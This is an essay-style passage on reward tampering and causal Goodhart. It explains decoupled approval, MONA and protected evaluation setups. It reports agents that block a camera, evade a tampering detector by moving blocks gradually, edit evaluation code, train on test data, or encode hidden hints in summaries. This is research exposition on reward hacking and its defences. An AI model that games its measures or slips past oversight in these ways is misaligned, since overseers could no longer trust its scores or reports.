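Here the goal is survival and the measure is a steady heartbeat. If irregular beats were only a sign of heart damage, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged. Since it more than doubled, the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way. A simple graph that fits is

heart damage → irregular heartbeats ← drug

heart damage → death ← drug

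Nobody had tampered with the monitors, so protecting them better would have saved no lives. Doctors needed to know how the drugs affected survival, and they learned this from a trial that counted deaths. That knowledge was limited to the heart conditions the trial covered, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to apply it to others. Doctors could also have safely used irregular heartbeats only to select at-risk patients, because that doesn't change anybody's heartbeat.

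Now suppose that a clinic earns a bonus for each patient whose recording shows a steady heartbeat, and that it edits the recordings. This is causal Goodhart too, but the clinic already knows that editing a file doesn't help anybody's heart. The remedy is to keep the recordings where the clinic can't change them. The clinic would still have a reason to prescribe the dangerous drugs, so its managers also need to change the bonus to depend on survival instead of heartbeats. They would still need to protect the records after that change.

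### Making tampering pointless

Krakovna and Kumar, who matched tampering to causal Goodhart, point to another kind of remedy, changing the causal graph so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. Both worked on a version called decoupled approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and reports tests of it.

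In ordinary training, an agent acts and then gets feedback on that action, so an action that tampers with the feedback can improve its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and it learns only from the rating. The supervisor considers each action's long-term consequences, so the agent can simply favour the highest-rated action.

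A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor is giving at the time. The agent currently works half the time and tampers the other half.

| Action the supervisor rates | Rating received while the agent works | Rating received while the agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
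| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor always rates what the agent is doing. The agent compares 1 for working with 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, it compares the averages of 6 and 5, and learns to work. Tampering still inflates the ratings, but it inflates both by the same amount:

action rated → rating ← tampering ← action carried out

Uesato and colleagues prove that one version of the method teaches the agent, on average, what untampered ratings would. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it covers a constant bias but not overwriting. If tampering replaced every rating with 10, the averages in the example would be 5.5 and 5. Working would still have the higher average, but by half as much, and an agent that tampered all the time would learn nothing.

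The method has more trouble with what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular, as the shower does in the house robot example. Suppose that tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering. The average rating is then 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper. The outcome depends on how often the agent tampers at first. If it tampered less than 10 per cent of the time, the average rating for tampering would be below 1 and the agent would learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, for this sort of reason, the method can succeed even when the conditions of their proof don't hold.

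### Does it work in practice?

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points. The table gives results for one task. Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways to train an agent.

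| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

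The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate probably reflects accidents. The better version of decoupled approval did no worse than that. But most of the improvement came from using approval at all. Agents that learnt from approval of their own actions had no reason to go out of their way to tamper, and tampered mainly when they came across a block while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained.

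Penalties for tampering failed. The detector had worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained with it learnt to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The researchers used a neural network that had already learnt the task from the true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing what they lead to. *REALab* (2020), which describes the simulated world, also acknowledges that this world offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real one.

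Later research shows that much depends on where the ratings come from. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents to maximize only immediate reward and a supervisor's forecast of each action's usefulness. One test is a grid game that ends once a camera sees a box go into a hole. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera with one box so it can score with both, but an agent trained by their method does not.

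They also tried a variant related to decoupled approval, in which a frozen copy of the agent finished the task and the result determined the rating. Reward hacking returned. In one task, the agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicants' nationality. It learnt to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used the hints to decide on the loans. This wasn't a direct test of Uesato and colleagues' method, but it suggests that a supervisor should judge whether an action seems sensible rather than rate its results, because rating results gives the agent a reason to manipulate them.

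In the published data on the camera game, the agent hacked its reward 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training and never with an ideal supervisor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal supervisor with one that had learnt from examples. In the best run the agent still never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the ideal supervisor. The training was very short, and an agent that rarely succeeds at anything may also fail to tamper. Removing the incentive to tamper doesn't supply a good measure, and without one the agent may learn very little.

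### A better measure or better protection?

The case for merging the categories is that every example has the same fault, an unguarded route into M. An engineer can look for such routes without deciding which of them count as tampering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes this approach. The model's developers found that coding agents were looking up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. The developers now have another AI agent search the training tasks for leaks and other weaknesses, and they fix what it finds until it can find no more. This kind of search would also catch debatable cases of tampering, such as GPT-5's false comparison.

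An engineer who knows that a route exists may still not know how to close it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that build small prediction models and report their accuracy. An agent could cheat by editing the program that calculates accuracy or by training its model on the test data. Without restrictions, agents tampered with the evaluation program in about half of the episodes. Calculating the score with a protected copy of the program reduced successful tampering to zero, though it made a typical run 25 to 31 per cent longer.

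Atinafu and Cohen also wrote a scripted attack that tried both kinds of cheating. With only the evaluation program protected, the attack still succeeded every time by using the test data. With only the test data protected, it succeeded every time by editing the program. Both kinds of cheating are causal Goodhart, but stopping the attack required both restrictions.

Some routes stay open however well the engineer restricts access. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps the expected answers and the final verdict away from anything an agent's code can control. Most of the attacks that still passed exploited weak tests in the original tasks. If a test accepts wrong programs, someone has to write a better one.

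Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* helps explain when a measure needs replacing. In its model, value depends on several features, and the proxy covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will stop putting effort into originality. Neth shows that this is worse than doing nothing if the department's work now has some originality and losing all of it would outweigh any gain in output.

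Neth considers two practical responses, which are to change the proxy over time and to stop optimising when things get worse. Neither is enough by itself to deal with tampering. In Neth's model, the proxy fails because it leaves something out, but an agent can overwrite even a score that leaves out nothing, so adding features to the score wouldn't help. Stopping in time requires a way to tell that things are getting worse, which Neth admits is difficult. The CAST researchers could stop giving the two drugs because they were counting deaths. A designer who sees only forged readings will see steady improvement and have no reason to stop.

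Defenders of the merged category could divide it further, using Mateusz's distinction between learning the wrong causal graph and failing to foresee that one's own action will work through "invisible side channels". Tampering would fall into the second subtype, but so would the heart drugs, which affected survival by a route that doctors had overlooked, and the two cases would still need different remedies.

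Decoupled approval is another reason to keep tampering separate, because it doesn't help with other kinds of causal Goodhart. If a supervisor rates the boat's actions by the game's points, circling the lagoon will get a higher rating than racing, whichever action the boat is taking at the time, so the boat will still learn to circle. But tampering isn't a uniform category by this standard, since decoupled approval can fail against self-aggrandizing actions and constant overwriting.

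The distinction is therefore more useful to an engineer than the merged category, although the merged category helps engineers see where problems might arise. The engineer can ask whether the measure would be good enough if the agent couldn't interfere with it. The heart drugs needed a better measure, because the recordings were accurate and still misleading. When a coding model rewrites a sound set of tests, the original measure was good enough, so the remedy is to protect the tests or remove the model's reason to change them.

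The question is harder when the measure is a person's opinion. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that learns to satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. One could say that the system has tampered with its users' preferences, or that satisfaction was a poor measure of how well it served them. The designers would probably have to limit its influence on users and find a measure that doesn't depend only on what users say they want.
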